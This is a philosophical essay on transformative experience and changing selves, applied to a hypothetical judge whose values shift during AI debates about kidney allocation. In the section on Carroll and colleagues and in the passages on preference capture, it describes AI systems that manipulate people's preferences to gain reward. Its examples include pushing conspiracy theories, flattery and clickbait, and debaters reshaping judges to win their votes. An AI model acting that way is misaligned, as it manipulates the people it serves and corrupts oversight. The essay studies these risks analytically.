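She distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It transforms them epistemically if it teaches them what something is like and they could only have learned this by going through it. It transforms them personally if it radically changes what it is like to be them, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time has the epistemic effect but rarely the personal one. Having a first child has both for most people, and philosophers now call an experience with both effects a transformative experience.

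Paul explains the epistemic effect with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the physics and neuroscience of colour, but learns something new when she first sees red. Before she leaves the room, she can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly.

This is a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, which tells a person to pick the act with the highest expected value,

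$$EU(\text{act})=\sum_o P(o\mid\text{act})\,U(o),$$

where $P$ is the probability of an outcome $o$ and $U$ its value to her. A childless person who wants to decide by what parenthood will be like has no way to fill in $U$. On that basis, Paul concludes, it isn't rational to have a child, and it isn't rational to stay childless either. A lucky guess at the value wouldn't help, because the person had no grounds for it. Special rules for choosing under ignorance don't help either. One of them, maximin, picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad. It does without probabilities, but it still requires knowing how bad each outcome is.

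The personal effect raises a separate problem. The philosopher Bykvist describes someone deciding whether to have children. She is career-driven now but expects to become family-oriented, so she could decide by her current preferences or by the ones she expects to have, and these may conflict.

Only part of this applies to the organ judge. Paul sets moral considerations aside and discusses people who choose by how their own lives will feel. The judge is choosing a rule for patients, and how it feels to her to favour life-years hardly matters to them. So the epistemic problem mainly affects whether she can rationally agree to serve as a judge, while the question of which self to consult affects the verdict.

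### Whether a debate could transform anyone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* lists changes of ideology as possible examples, and cites philosophers who argue that religious conversions transform people in Paul's sense. Losing a faith seems to qualify too. Someone who gradually leaves a religion through several years of reading may also lose her idea of what death is and most of her friends. She could hardly have imagined that life while she still believed. Universities also advertise that long study will change their students.

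It isn't clear how much arguments contribute to these transformations. In the encyclopedia's main example, a blinding vision converts Saul on the road to Damascus. Students also spend years among new people, far from home. The reader who leaves her religion has to live through the loss as well as follow the reasoning.

There is also good reason to think that arguments alone can't have the epistemic effect. Text can't show Mary what red looks like, but she could read the transcript of any AI debate in her black-and-white room and miss nothing in it, because the debate consists of text. People can preview an argument, summarise it and pass it on. A lecturer who has never believed utilitarianism can still teach the case for it and predict fairly well whom a utilitarian would give the kidney to.

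Understanding an argument is different from being convinced by it, though, and the lecturer may have no idea what it would be like to care only about total welfare. This is a fair reply, but it concerns the personal effect. A debate might replace someone's core preferences without teaching her anything she couldn't have learned from a summary. Such a debate would not meet Paul's definition, but it would still leave the health service with two judges who disagree.

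It is unclear whether a shift in one weight is deep enough to transform a judge. In studies that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people took moral traits and personality to be the most central parts of a self, so a new view of fairness is a better candidate than a new taste in music. But Ullmann-Margalit, a philosopher whose work on big decisions preceded Paul's, thought of such changes as irrevocable, and the judge's shift may well fade. One debate probably doesn't transform many people, though a thousand sessions might. Similarly, in Paul's account of love, no single coffee or dinner transforms anyone, but after some decades a person may find that she couldn't have imagined who she has become.

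### Relying on other people's reports

Paul's critics mostly attack the claim that a person can't know the value of an experience before having it. Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony*, argues that even if a woman can't know what parenthood is like, she can decide rationally by relying on what parents report about its value. Harman considers the objection that parents may overrate parenthood because they're glad their particular children exist. Their gladness is reasonable even if their lives are worse for having children. She thinks it's still reasonable in general to rely on testimony about the value of people's lives.

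Former judges would be less reliable witnesses than parents because they would assess the change by their new weights. A parent can at least notice that she is exhausted and poor, even though she still loves her child.

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) makes the same point as Harman with a purer example, a fairground "Mystery Closet" that gives visitors an experience almost nobody has had before. Entry is free, and all of the thousands of visitors say they greatly valued the experience, so it would be rational to go in without any idea of what happens inside. The paper adds two sources of evidence besides testimony. One is behaviour, which shows that a dog racing around a beach is enjoying itself even though no human knows what that is like. The other is resemblance, since someone who hates anchovies and soy sauce can expect to dislike Vegemite.

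Even when reports are mixed, a person can in principle calculate the expected value of trying durian without knowing its taste. If half of those who try it quite like it and half feel slightly sick, she might set the first outcome at +2 and the second at −1, which gives an expected value of $0.5\times2+0.5\times(-1)=0.5$. On this view, Paul fails to distinguish two kinds of ignorance. Mary doesn't know what a given experience is like, and she also doesn't know which of many experiences she will have, pleasant or frightening. The second is ordinary uncertainty, which decision theory is designed to handle.

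Paul replies that choosing this way ignores the chooser's own point of view. She imagines Anne, who has always believed that a child would make her miserable but has one anyway because she knows it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre, but Dougherty and colleagues think Anne has simply learned something about what will satisfy her own preferences. An organ judge would find it hard to share Paul's worry in any case, since the judge's task was never to express herself.

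Their stronger concession is about cases where the evidence is thin. They borrow Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody knows how confident to be that the next item will be toothpaste. The evidence about long service as a debate judge is similarly thin, because nobody has yet judged a thousand debates between systems trained to win them.

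Dougherty and colleagues also leave the question of the two selves open. In standard decision theory, what is rational depends on a person's present preferences. If her future preferences matter too, the theory must be extended, and they regard this as an old problem unrelated to Mary.

### Choosing reasonably, and aspiring

Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that people can choose rationally when the choice will change them. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she discussed decisions that alter a person's core beliefs and desires and cannot be undone. The person will assess the options differently afterward, so there is no fixed standard for finding the best one. Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people act reasonably instead, by limiting the break with their old lives and keeping a way out. For example, a couple might live together before they marry.

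The health service could follow this advice by using short trial debates and long pauses. It can also keep the original judge's ratings on file, so that it can reverse the verdict even if the change in her is permanent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a series of reasonable steps can add up to a change that nobody could rationally make all at once. The eight debates that each moved the judge's weight by 0.05 suggest that it can, and that a gradual approach may only make the change harder to notice.

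Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. A person can decide whether she wants to find out who she will become without knowing who that will be. Critics reply that this is a poor reason to have a child, whose interests are also at stake. Patients waiting for kidneys could make the same complaint about a judge who took part out of curiosity about herself.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) offers a better fit. Someone who sets out to appreciate wine can't yet say what she hopes to taste. She acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, provisional reasons directed at a good she grasps only dimly. A transformation that looks sudden is often one moment in a longer effort of this kind, as when people spend years thinking about children before becoming parents.

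On Callard's account, it matters what the judge was trying to do when the debate began. If she already suspected that her idea of fairness was shallow and wanted to understand it better, the original judge and the later one are stages of one project, and the original has a reason to welcome the later one. If she only came to settle a question about kidneys, the same shift in weights didn't result from her own effort. Aspiration can also go wrong, since a debater could mislead her about the good she is seeking. And because the project is hers, the public may never have wanted her to undertake it.

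### Giving each self a weight

Richard Pettigrew keeps the standard theory and adds the other selves to it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person should maximise a weighted sum of how much her past, present and future selves value an outcome:

$$V(o)=\sum_i a_i\,u_i(o),\qquad \sum_i a_i=1.$$

Here $u_i$ is the value that self $i$ gives to outcome $o$, and $a_i$ is that self's weight.

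Let option A be the younger-first rule, worth 3 to the original judge and 7 to the changed judge. Let option B be strict waiting order, worth 6 to the original judge and 4 to the changed judge. If the original judge's weight is $a$, the two options are worth

$$V(A)=3a+7(1-a)=7-4a,\qquad V(B)=6a+4(1-a)=4+2a.$$

A wins only if $7-4a>4+2a$, which means $a$ is below 0.5. With equal weights, both options score 5 and the method doesn't choose between them.

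Pettigrew also allows for uncertainty about what the later self will want. Suppose the service must choose a rule before the debate, and knows that four in five judges change as this one did and the fifth keeps her original values. The expected value to the later self is $0.8\times7+0.2\times3=6.2$ for A and $0.8\times4+0.2\times6=4.4$ for B. A now wins only if $a$ is below 0.375.

Paul objected in 2022 that this treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. That objection is serious for someone planning her own life, but it counts for less here because the health service is a separate party that has to compare what the judge's two selves want.

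Comparing the numbers is a bigger problem. Write $g_0$ for the original judge's lead for B over A and $g_1$ for the changed judge's lead for A over B. Then A wins when

$$a<\frac{g_1}{g_0+g_1}.$$

Both leads are 3 in the example, which is why the threshold is 0.5. If the debate had left the judge more excitable, so that she rated A at 10 and B at 4, her lead would be 6 and the threshold would rise to two thirds. The larger lead may mean that she cares twice as much, or just that she is using bigger numbers. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the selves' scales, but research on how disabled people rate their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult even when they involve only one person.

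### What could set the weight

Before it sets any weight, the service should give the original judge the facts. Otherwise, part of the weight on the changed judge only reflects the information she has gained. With the new survival figures, the new view of fairness and her old weights, the original judge rated the younger-first rule at 5 instead of 3. If her score for waiting order stays at 6, B's lead in her scores shrinks to 1, and A wins whenever $a$ is below $3/(1+3)=0.75$.

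One option is to weight each self by how long she lasts. A lasting change would then favour the changed judge, while a self changed only by a mood that fades in weeks would get almost no weight. But this gives a persuader a reason to make its effects permanent, whatever those effects are.

Another is the judge's own attitude. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He tells his wife to regard the loss of his ideals as his death. In effect, he sets $a$ at 1. His older self may think this absurd, and his wife must then choose which of the two to follow. Families face the same choice when someone with dementia seems content with a life she rejected in earlier instructions.

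The judge's task seems to me the best candidate, though it moves part of the argument elsewhere.

If the service appointed her to report what people like her already value, $a$ should be close to 1. If the service wanted the considered view that Irving and Askell describe, $a$ should be much lower. Choosing $a$ to suit the judge's task resembles the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to align each AI system with standards for its role. The service would have to define the task before the debate, because afterwards each side would pick the description that suits it.

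### A later self that the persuader made

Deciding which self counts is harder when a debater has changed the judge to win her vote. A new mother has also been changed by an earlier choice, but nobody changed her to win her vote. Debate training favours whatever methods produce judges who vote for the debater. Giving such a judge a share of the decision is a bit like letting a chairman appoint new committee members on the morning of the vote.

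The weight then determines how much a debater must change the judge to win. With $a=0.4$ and an original lead of 3 for B, the younger-first debater needs a changed judge who prefers A by more than 2 points. With $a=0.6$, that preference must exceed 4.5 points. The largest possible lead on a scale from 0 to 10 is 10, so above $a=10/13$, or about 0.77, no change in the judge can overturn her original view. A weight that high blocks capture completely, but it also blocks the slaveholder's change of heart if he started with the same lead.

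Lowering a later self's weight whenever a persuader produced her wouldn't solve the problem, because persuaders produce every changed judge in a debate, including those who changed for excellent reasons. The service would have to discount only the captured judges, and if it could identify them, it would hardly need the weights. Restricting the sum to selves who come to exist, as Briggs suggests for a single life, doesn't help either, because the debaters influence which selves those are.

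### Eight targets for an AI system

Carroll and colleagues show that a designer faces the same difficulty when choosing what an AI system should maximise. Their model extends the Markov decision process, the usual description of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward. The standard version has a set of situations $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $T$ for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function. They add a set $\Theta$ of states of mind, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$, and let the AI system's actions change the state of mind as well:

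$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle,\qquad T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

A state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. (In these formulas, $a_t$ is an action, not the weight $a$.) Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which scores 0. Bob hates the idea at first, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every later showing at +100. Three showings are worth $-100+100+100=100$ if each is scored by the preferences Bob has at the time. They would be worth 300 by his final preferences and −300 by his initial ones.

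Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment. The table applies each one to Bob as he is at the start and lists its nearest equivalent in debate.

| Notion | Whose scores the system maximises | Shows Bob conspiracies? | Equivalent in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Yes | Each judge scores the period she lives through |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Yes | The changed judge scores everything |
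| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | No | The original judge scores everything |
| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have had without the system | No | The judge as she would be by now without a debate |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, provided that the system doesn't alter how he develops | No | Only debates that leave the judge as she would have been |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, ignoring all later steps | No | The judge's reaction to each statement as she hears it |
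| Privileged reward | Those of one Bob whom the designer picks as correct | Depends on the pick | An idealised judge |
| ParetoUD | Those of every possible Bob, each of whom can veto anything worse than inaction | No | The original judge and every judge a debate could produce |

Final reward and initial reward are the two ends of Pettigrew's scale, where $a$ is 0 and 1 respectively. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual training of chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, close to final reward, and they see flattery as a predictable result of that training.

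Real-time reward also leads the system to convert Bob, even though it sounds more respectful. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person who can move from one state of mind to another but not back. If the average reward available after the change is sufficiently higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about, because it gives up reward once and gains more at every later step. A system that advised on transplants for years would have the same incentive to act early to make its judge easier to please.

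Five of the notions imply that we should leave Bob alone, which looks right. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. Suppose Bob is a slaveholder who can't bear to hear from people who escaped slavery, but would be grateful afterwards if he did. Because the mathematics is identical in both stories, these five notions also imply that we should never let him hear them.

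Several of these cautious notions also permit bad influence in other cases. Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial reward will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he values each step at −10 once he is a poet. Maximising natural shifts reward has the same result, because without the system Derek would have gone on longing to be a poet. So does maximising privileged reward, if the designer picks the Derek who longs to write. In the organ case, a judge who wishes she were more hard-headed could end up as miserable as Derek if a system tried to fulfil that wish.

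Myopic reward also fails, but because some harmful influence works immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that ignores later steps will choose it every time. A debater rewarded for the judge's reaction to each statement would probably begin with the violinist.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid such harm. It accepts a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing on every reward function, and then picks one that no other acceptable policy beats on every reward function. Suppose the present rule is strict waiting order, and someone proposes option C, which keeps the queue but lets a younger patient move up when she would gain far more years. The original judge rates C at 6.5 and the changed judge rates it at 5.5. Both prefer it to waiting order, so it passes, while the younger-first rule fails because the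 original judge prefers waiting order. Under Pettigrew's method, C is worth $5.5+a$ and beats both other options whenever $a$ is above 0.3, so a good compromise can make the exact weight much less important.

ParetoUD, however, gives a veto to every judge the debaters could have produced, not only to these two. Skilful debaters could probably produce one who detests C. As the systems become more persuasive, there are more possible judges to satisfy, until perhaps only inaction passes. If the present rule is a bad one, keeping it would harm patients.

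Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it, and they suggest aiming for acceptable trade-offs. They also acknowledge that their reward functions score actions but can't directly score the move from one state of mind to another, so the model doesn't separately represent a person's approval of how she changed.

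Constrained real-time reward would be the strictest rule for a debate, and would in fact forbid it altogether, because a state of mind includes beliefs and so telling the judge the survival figures counts as altering how she develops. A designer could relax the rule by protecting only the weight she gives each consideration and letting her beliefs change. The organ judge could then move from 3 to 5 but no further, and a slaveholder who already knew the facts wouldn't change his view at all.

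## The changed judge as adviser to the person she was

The health service could ask the judge who now rates the younger-first rule at 7 to advise on behalf of her earlier self, who rated it at 3, instead of choosing between the two. She has heard the arguments and once held the other view, and an adviser can recommend something for another person without wanting it for herself. Philosophers developed this idea while trying to define what is good for someone who is wrong about her own interests.

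### What an idealised judge would want

People often want different things once they know more, and what they want later usually looks like the better guide. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty person who would stop wanting the liquid in a glass on learning that it was poison. Several philosophers have built on cases like this to define what is good, or right, as whatever an idealised judge would want. This judge is an imagined version of a person with full information and sound reasoning.

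Roderick Firth applied the idea to right and wrong in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his account, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them vividly. The observer is also consistent, has no stake in the outcome or attachment to anyone involved, and is otherwise a normal human being.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a person's desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for bringing the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. If a patient refuses a transplant because he wrongly thinks he would spend a year in bed afterwards, his aversion to it probably wouldn't survive.

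Peter Railton argues in *Facts and Values* (1986) that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed about his situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. Elsewhere he gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the uninformed Lonnie to want clear liquids instead.

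A judge who has been through a good debate seems closer to being such a person. She knows the survival figures and has watched each debater attack the other's mistakes. But she isn't that person yet, and how her views change can depend on how she got her information. J. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that people respond differently to different representations. The organ judge might react differently to a survival table and to a film of a patient on dialysis, though both are accurate.

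The accounts also disagree about whom an improved judge speaks for. Firth took "right" to mean the same for everyone, so a health service that accepted his view would look for the judge who came closest to his observer, whether or not she resembled the public. In Railton's account, the informed Lonnie settles only what is good for Lonnie, and by the same logic an improved organ judge has authority only over her own earlier self. Smith (1995), in *Internal Reasons*, would reconcile the two accounts by holding that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. Other philosophers doubt this, and no one can test it without fully rational people to compare.

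### A need that the debate removes

Suppose the health service holds another debate, on whether its AI system must write an explanation for every patient it passes over. The debaters spend several days taking the same judge through the system's reasoning, until she can predict its decisions and knows the reason for each. She would learn nothing from a written explanation, and she would rather doctors spent the time with their patients than checking paperwork, so she votes against the requirement. But the people she represents haven't studied the system, and a woman of 64 who has just been passed over for a kidney still needs to know why.

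The conditional fallacy, as it applies here, is the error of defining what is good for someone by what she would want under conditions that themselves change what is good for her. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named the fallacy and found it in the work of many philosophers, including John Rawls's definition of "good". For example, suppose we define what is good for patients as whatever they would want after hearing every reason. They wouldn't want explanations by then, so the definition implies that explanations do them no good now. This is obviously wrong, because they would stop needing explanations only after hearing every reason.

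Write $G(x)$ for "x is good for her", $I$ for "she is idealised" and $W(x)$ for "she wants x". The faulty definition is

$$G(x)\iff\big(I\mathrel{\square\!\!\rightarrow}W(x)\big),$$

where the boxed arrow reads "if this were so, that would be so". It fails whenever making $I$ true would change whether $x$ is good for her. An explanation is good for the patient as she is now, when $I$ is false, and would stop being good for her if $I$ were true.

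The same problem affects anything that is good for a person because of her limits. Tubert (2016) points out in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* that someone may have good reason to look for information or to become more rational, but a perfectly informed and rational version of her would not want to do either.

### The defeated squash player

Smith's best-known example, adapted from one by Gary Watson, shows how copying an improved self can do harm. After a humiliating defeat, a squash player is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walks over, she will lose control and hit her opponent. So she ought to leave the court and calm down, which the rational version has no reason to do because she is already calm.

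Smith therefore distinguishes two ways of using an improved self. On the example model, a person should do what her improved self would do, while on the advice model she should do what her improved self would want her to do, given what she is actually like. Railton's definition fits the advice model because it concerns what the informed person would want his uninformed self to want. Shemmer (2011) also classes it as an advice model in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. The judge who voted against written explanations was serving as an example. As an adviser, she would remember that the patients missed the debate and would recommend explanations that she doesn't want for herself.

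Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, disputes that this is an improvement, arguing that the example model can handle Smith's cases and that the advice model loses something important. Many philosophers think a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it. On the advice model, a reason might motivate nobody, because the angry player doesn't want to leave the court and the calm one doesn't need to.

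Tubert replies that a good adviser takes account of what the person is capable of and what she fundamentally wants. The advice then always appeals to a motive the person already has, even if she hasn't seen the connection. She must be able to act for that reason, but she doesn't have to actually do so. This gives the health service a sensible limit on what its judge may recommend for the public, because she is no longer advising people with her old values if her case rests on something they couldn't recognise as a reason at all.

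### Two ballot questions

The health service can apply the advice model by asking the changed judge to answer two questions on one ballot:

1. What do you now prefer?
2. What should be done for people who hold the values you held before?

In the organ example, her answers differ. For the second question, she combines what she has learned with her old weights and rates the younger-first rule at 5. Suppose the new information doesn't affect how someone with her old weights would rate strict waiting order or the compromise between the two rules.

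| Option | What she now prefers | What suits her old values |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients first | 7 | 5 |
| Strict waiting order | 4 | 6 |
| Waiting order with exceptions for much larger gains | 5.5 | 6.5 |

She votes for the younger-first rule on the first question and for the compromise on the second. Without the compromise, she would vote for strict waiting order on the second question. If the service refuses to count her new view of fairness as learning, the younger-first rule scores only $0.4\times8+0.6\times2=4.4$ on the second question, and the ranking stays the same.

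The wording of the second question matters because an adviser in Railton's sense bases her advice on her own improved wants. The changed judge could honestly answer that such people should have the younger-first rule, and would be grateful for it if they had heard what she heard. Her two answers would then always agree, and the health service would learn nothing from the second. So the health service has to tell her which parts of her old outlook to hold fixed.

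Tubert draws that line by separating desires that depend on other desires from those that don't. Someone may want to catch the number 5 bus only because she wants to go to the beach and believes the bus goes there. If it doesn't, a good adviser ignores her desire for the bus and respects her desire for the beach. The organ judge's original opposition to the younger-first rule was partly like the desire for the bus, since it depended on a mistake about survival. Her greater concern for fairness than for life-years looks more like the desire for the beach. But people often don't know which of their values rest on a belief. Perhaps she cared so much about a fair queue because she thought doctors couldn't predict survival. If so, an adviser who knows that they can may also revise how much weight to give fairness.

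Advice for people with the old values should also take into account how they will behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 donated kidneys a year now give patients an average of 10 extra years each, and would give 12 each under the younger-first rule. If more than a sixth of donors withdrew because they saw the rule as queue-jumping, patients would gain fewer years in total than they do today. A public that shared the changed judge's values wouldn't withdraw, just as a calm player could safely shake hands. The judge may think of this when she answers the first question, but the second prompts her to consider it.

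### Whether one person can compare every perspective

An adviser has to understand the life she is advising on. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no idealised person could understand all the lives someone might lead. Descriptions won't convey what some of them are like, so she would have to live them. If she lives them one after another and remembers each, her memories will change what the later ones are like. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who has never known other ways of living, which nobody could experience while remembering them. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she will have many verdicts reached by different standards and no neutral way to combine them.

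Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices that affect what a person will come to value, such as whether to live a religious or a secular life. She worries that appreciating a life properly takes a certain kind of personality, and nobody can have all of the required personalities at once. A devout believer and a detached sceptic each miss something that the other sees, so it may be that no human being could be a "fully informed person".

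The organ judge faces a smaller version of the problem. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Part of the appeal of a waiting list is that nobody has to trust a forecast of anyone's survival. A judge who has just mastered the forecasts may no longer appreciate why that was reassuring, and she will then give that reassurance too little weight when she answers for people who haven't seen the forecasts.

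Defenders have several replies. Murphy, who prefers a theory without idealisation, grants that requiring less than full information might avoid the objection. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument by the essayist Gwern, rejects the premise that an idealised judge must never err, because no way of making moral decisions could meet that standard. In work it surveys, Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa, also surveyed there, argues that an adviser can assess a life from facts about it without taking up the point of view of the person living it.

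These replies are fairly convincing for the health service's purposes. Its judge has to compare only three rules, rather than every life a person could lead, and a rough ranking would be enough. She also held one of the two perspectives until recently, so she needs to remember it rather than imagine it.

### Misremembering and contempt

People who have changed their minds are poor at remembering what they used to think. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their views on bussing pupils to integrate schools, and later placed them in discussion groups where a well-prepared student argued the other side. The discussions changed many students' views, and those students tended to remember their original position as close to their new one. An organ judge with the same tendency might recall her old weight on life-years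 as 0.6 instead of 0.4. She would then answer the second question with $0.6\times8+0.4\times3=6$, which ties the younger-first rule with strict waiting order.

Showing the changed judge the weights she gave beforehand would correct the figure, but it wouldn't make her sympathetic to her earlier self. Sobel suggests that an idealised self might have such contempt for the actual person's limits that it wished her dead. Gwern calls this an obvious anthropomorphism. That objection is reasonable for an abstract adviser with unlimited powers, but the changed judge is human, and converts are often impatient with people who still believe what they once did. She could follow the wording of the second question and still choose the least generous reading of her old values, for example by treating concern for the queue as mere fear of change.

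### Why the original judge should listen

Rosati also asks what gives the improved self any authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati argues in part that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. A fully informed version of someone might be a person she would hate to be, and then it is unclear why she should care what that version recommends. People also have ideals about what kind of person to become, and these can conflict with their present motives. Rosati claims that full-information accounts handle such ideals badly because they identify a person with her present motives.

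Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among her motives, so an informed self that starts from all her motives also starts from her ideals. If that is right, the second ballot question should cover the judge's ideals as well as her old weights. If the original judge wished that moving stories swayed her less, an adviser who respects that wish would discount the sympathy the debaters aroused. That adviser might be more faithful to her than her own first reaction to the violinist would have been.

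David Enoch raised a more basic doubt in *Why Idealize?* (2005). It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if what is valuable didn't depend on what anyone wants, improving the judge would help her find it. But in Brandt's and Railton's theories, a person's wants make things good for her, and Enoch asks why her improved wants should count for more than her actual ones.

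One answer is that information helps people get what they want. Loeb's thirsty person wants water, and when he learns about the poison, he sees that the glass doesn't contain what he wants. This answer works well for the judge's survival figures but hardly at all for her new weights. The second ballot question has a further advantage here because its answer doesn't depend on what she now wants. It asks what follows from the values she used to hold, so it makes sense to have the best-informed person work it out.

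### Choosing among idealised judges

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) disputes the assumption, made so far in this argument, that there is only one improved judge. The essay examines the view that things are valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value them. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, who would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. This idealised self wants a world of intricate machines that compute something Carlsmith can only compare to happiness and abstract jazz, and which he doesn't think is conscious. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. He can't tell whether his idealised self has seen something precious or gone badly wrong, and knowing that he would agree if he were idealised in the same way doesn't help him tell.

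His more ordinary case is a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether her idealised self has read it. She can't appeal to her real values, because on this view those are whatever idealisation produces.

Carlsmith considers several ways to pick the right procedure and finds problems with each. Full information is the most natural standard that doesn't refer to the person's own attitudes, but it doesn't tell her how to settle conflicts between her values, and the result may depend on the order in which she learns things. If she chooses the procedure by her present attitudes, she may be torn between several, and on this view she can't choose badly. If she chooses by her idealised attitudes, the reasoning is circular, and nearly any procedure, even brainwashing, will produce a person who approves of it. She could appoint copies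 of herself to check each step, but someone would then have to check the copies.

Debate has a modest version of this problem. If the five formats that would leave the judge's weight on life-years anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 all teach her the same facts, her support for the younger-first rule is $3+5w$ for a weight $w$, so it ranges from 4.5 to 7. Each format produces a well-informed judge, and the idea of an idealised judge gives no basis for choosing among them. Her answer to the second question is 5 in every case, provided that she remembers her old weights and applies them honestly.

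The second question is therefore less exposed to preference capture, because a debater gains nothing there by changing how she weighs her values. The debater would have to mislead her about the facts, which an opponent can check, or about what she used to value. But answering this question means ignoring moral progress. A former slaveholder who answered it faithfully would have to say which policy suits people who see nothing wrong with slavery. He would rightly refuse, or would answer the first question instead.

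Carlsmith offers defenders of idealisation two responses to the problem of many idealised selves. Most procedures may converge in the end, though nobody knows whether they do. Or some indeterminacy may be tolerable, because even selves who disagree can have much in common. He doubts, for example, that many of his own would devote themselves to eating bricks. All five organ judges might likewise agree that kidneys shouldn't go to the highest bidder, whatever they think about age. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a well-known proposal for very powerful AI systems that relies on this kind of agreement. Such a system would do what existing people would want if they knew and understood far more, but only to the extent that most of them would want the same things.

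Carlsmith prefers to treat idealised selves as advisers whom a person may follow or ignore, and to accept that deciding between them partly creates her values. That suits someone choosing for herself, but the changed judge is advising people who took no part in the debate. Her second answer fits them only if they held the values she used to hold. The 60% of the public who don't favour the younger-first rule share the original judge's reluctance, but some may object to any use of age, and others may distrust the survival figures.

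## Whether a changed panel still represents the public

No single adviser can share the values of a public that is split 40 to 60, so the health service could appoint a panel instead. Suppose it picks 100 people at random, and 40 of them favour giving younger patients priority, the same share as among the public. After watching the debate, 55 of them favour it. The panel now has a majority for a policy that most of the public still doesn't support.

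### Resembling, obeying and judging

Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that people use the word "represent" for several different relations. One is resemblance. John Adams wanted a legislature to be a portrait of the people in miniature, and pollsters want the same of a sample. Another is acting on instructions, as a union delegate does when he votes the way his branch told him to. A representative can also judge on other people's behalf. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgement and would betray them if he gave it up for their opinion. (He withdrew from the next election there when he saw that he would lose.)

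The debate has left the panel unlike the public, at least on this question, because 55% of its members now favor the younger-first rule, compared with 40% of the public. The panel may still be able to follow the public's instructions. Suppose the public had told it to approve the rule only if doing so would add at least a tenth to the total years of life transplants provide. Members who have come to like the rule for other reasons can still look up the figures and apply that test, just as the union delegate can cast a vote he disagrees with. The ballot question that asked the changed judge what suits people with her old values was an instruction of this kind.

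The panel may also still be able to judge on the public's behalf. If the public asked it to think the question through, its members had a duty to listen to the arguments and could change their minds without failing the public. On Pitkin's account, though, such representatives must still act in the interest of the people they represent and be responsive to them. They may sometimes go against those people's wishes, but they must then explain why in terms of those people's interests.

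Whether the panel can give such an explanation depends on what changed its mind. An opponent of the rule could accept new survival figures as a reason, but not the fact that the panel now cares less about fairness.

The health service could have measured current public opinion more cheaply and accurately with a survey than with a debate. If it wanted the panel's judgement instead, the fact that the panel's views no longer resemble the public's is not an objection by itself. But the service then needs some other reason to think that these 100 people are judging for the public and not just for themselves.

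### What the public would think

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, has offered such a reason since the 1980s, when he developed the deliberative poll. In these polls, a random sample of citizens takes a survey, reads briefing materials that experts have checked for balance, discusses the issue in small moderated groups, questions experts who disagree, and then takes a second survey. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has held more than 150 of these events.

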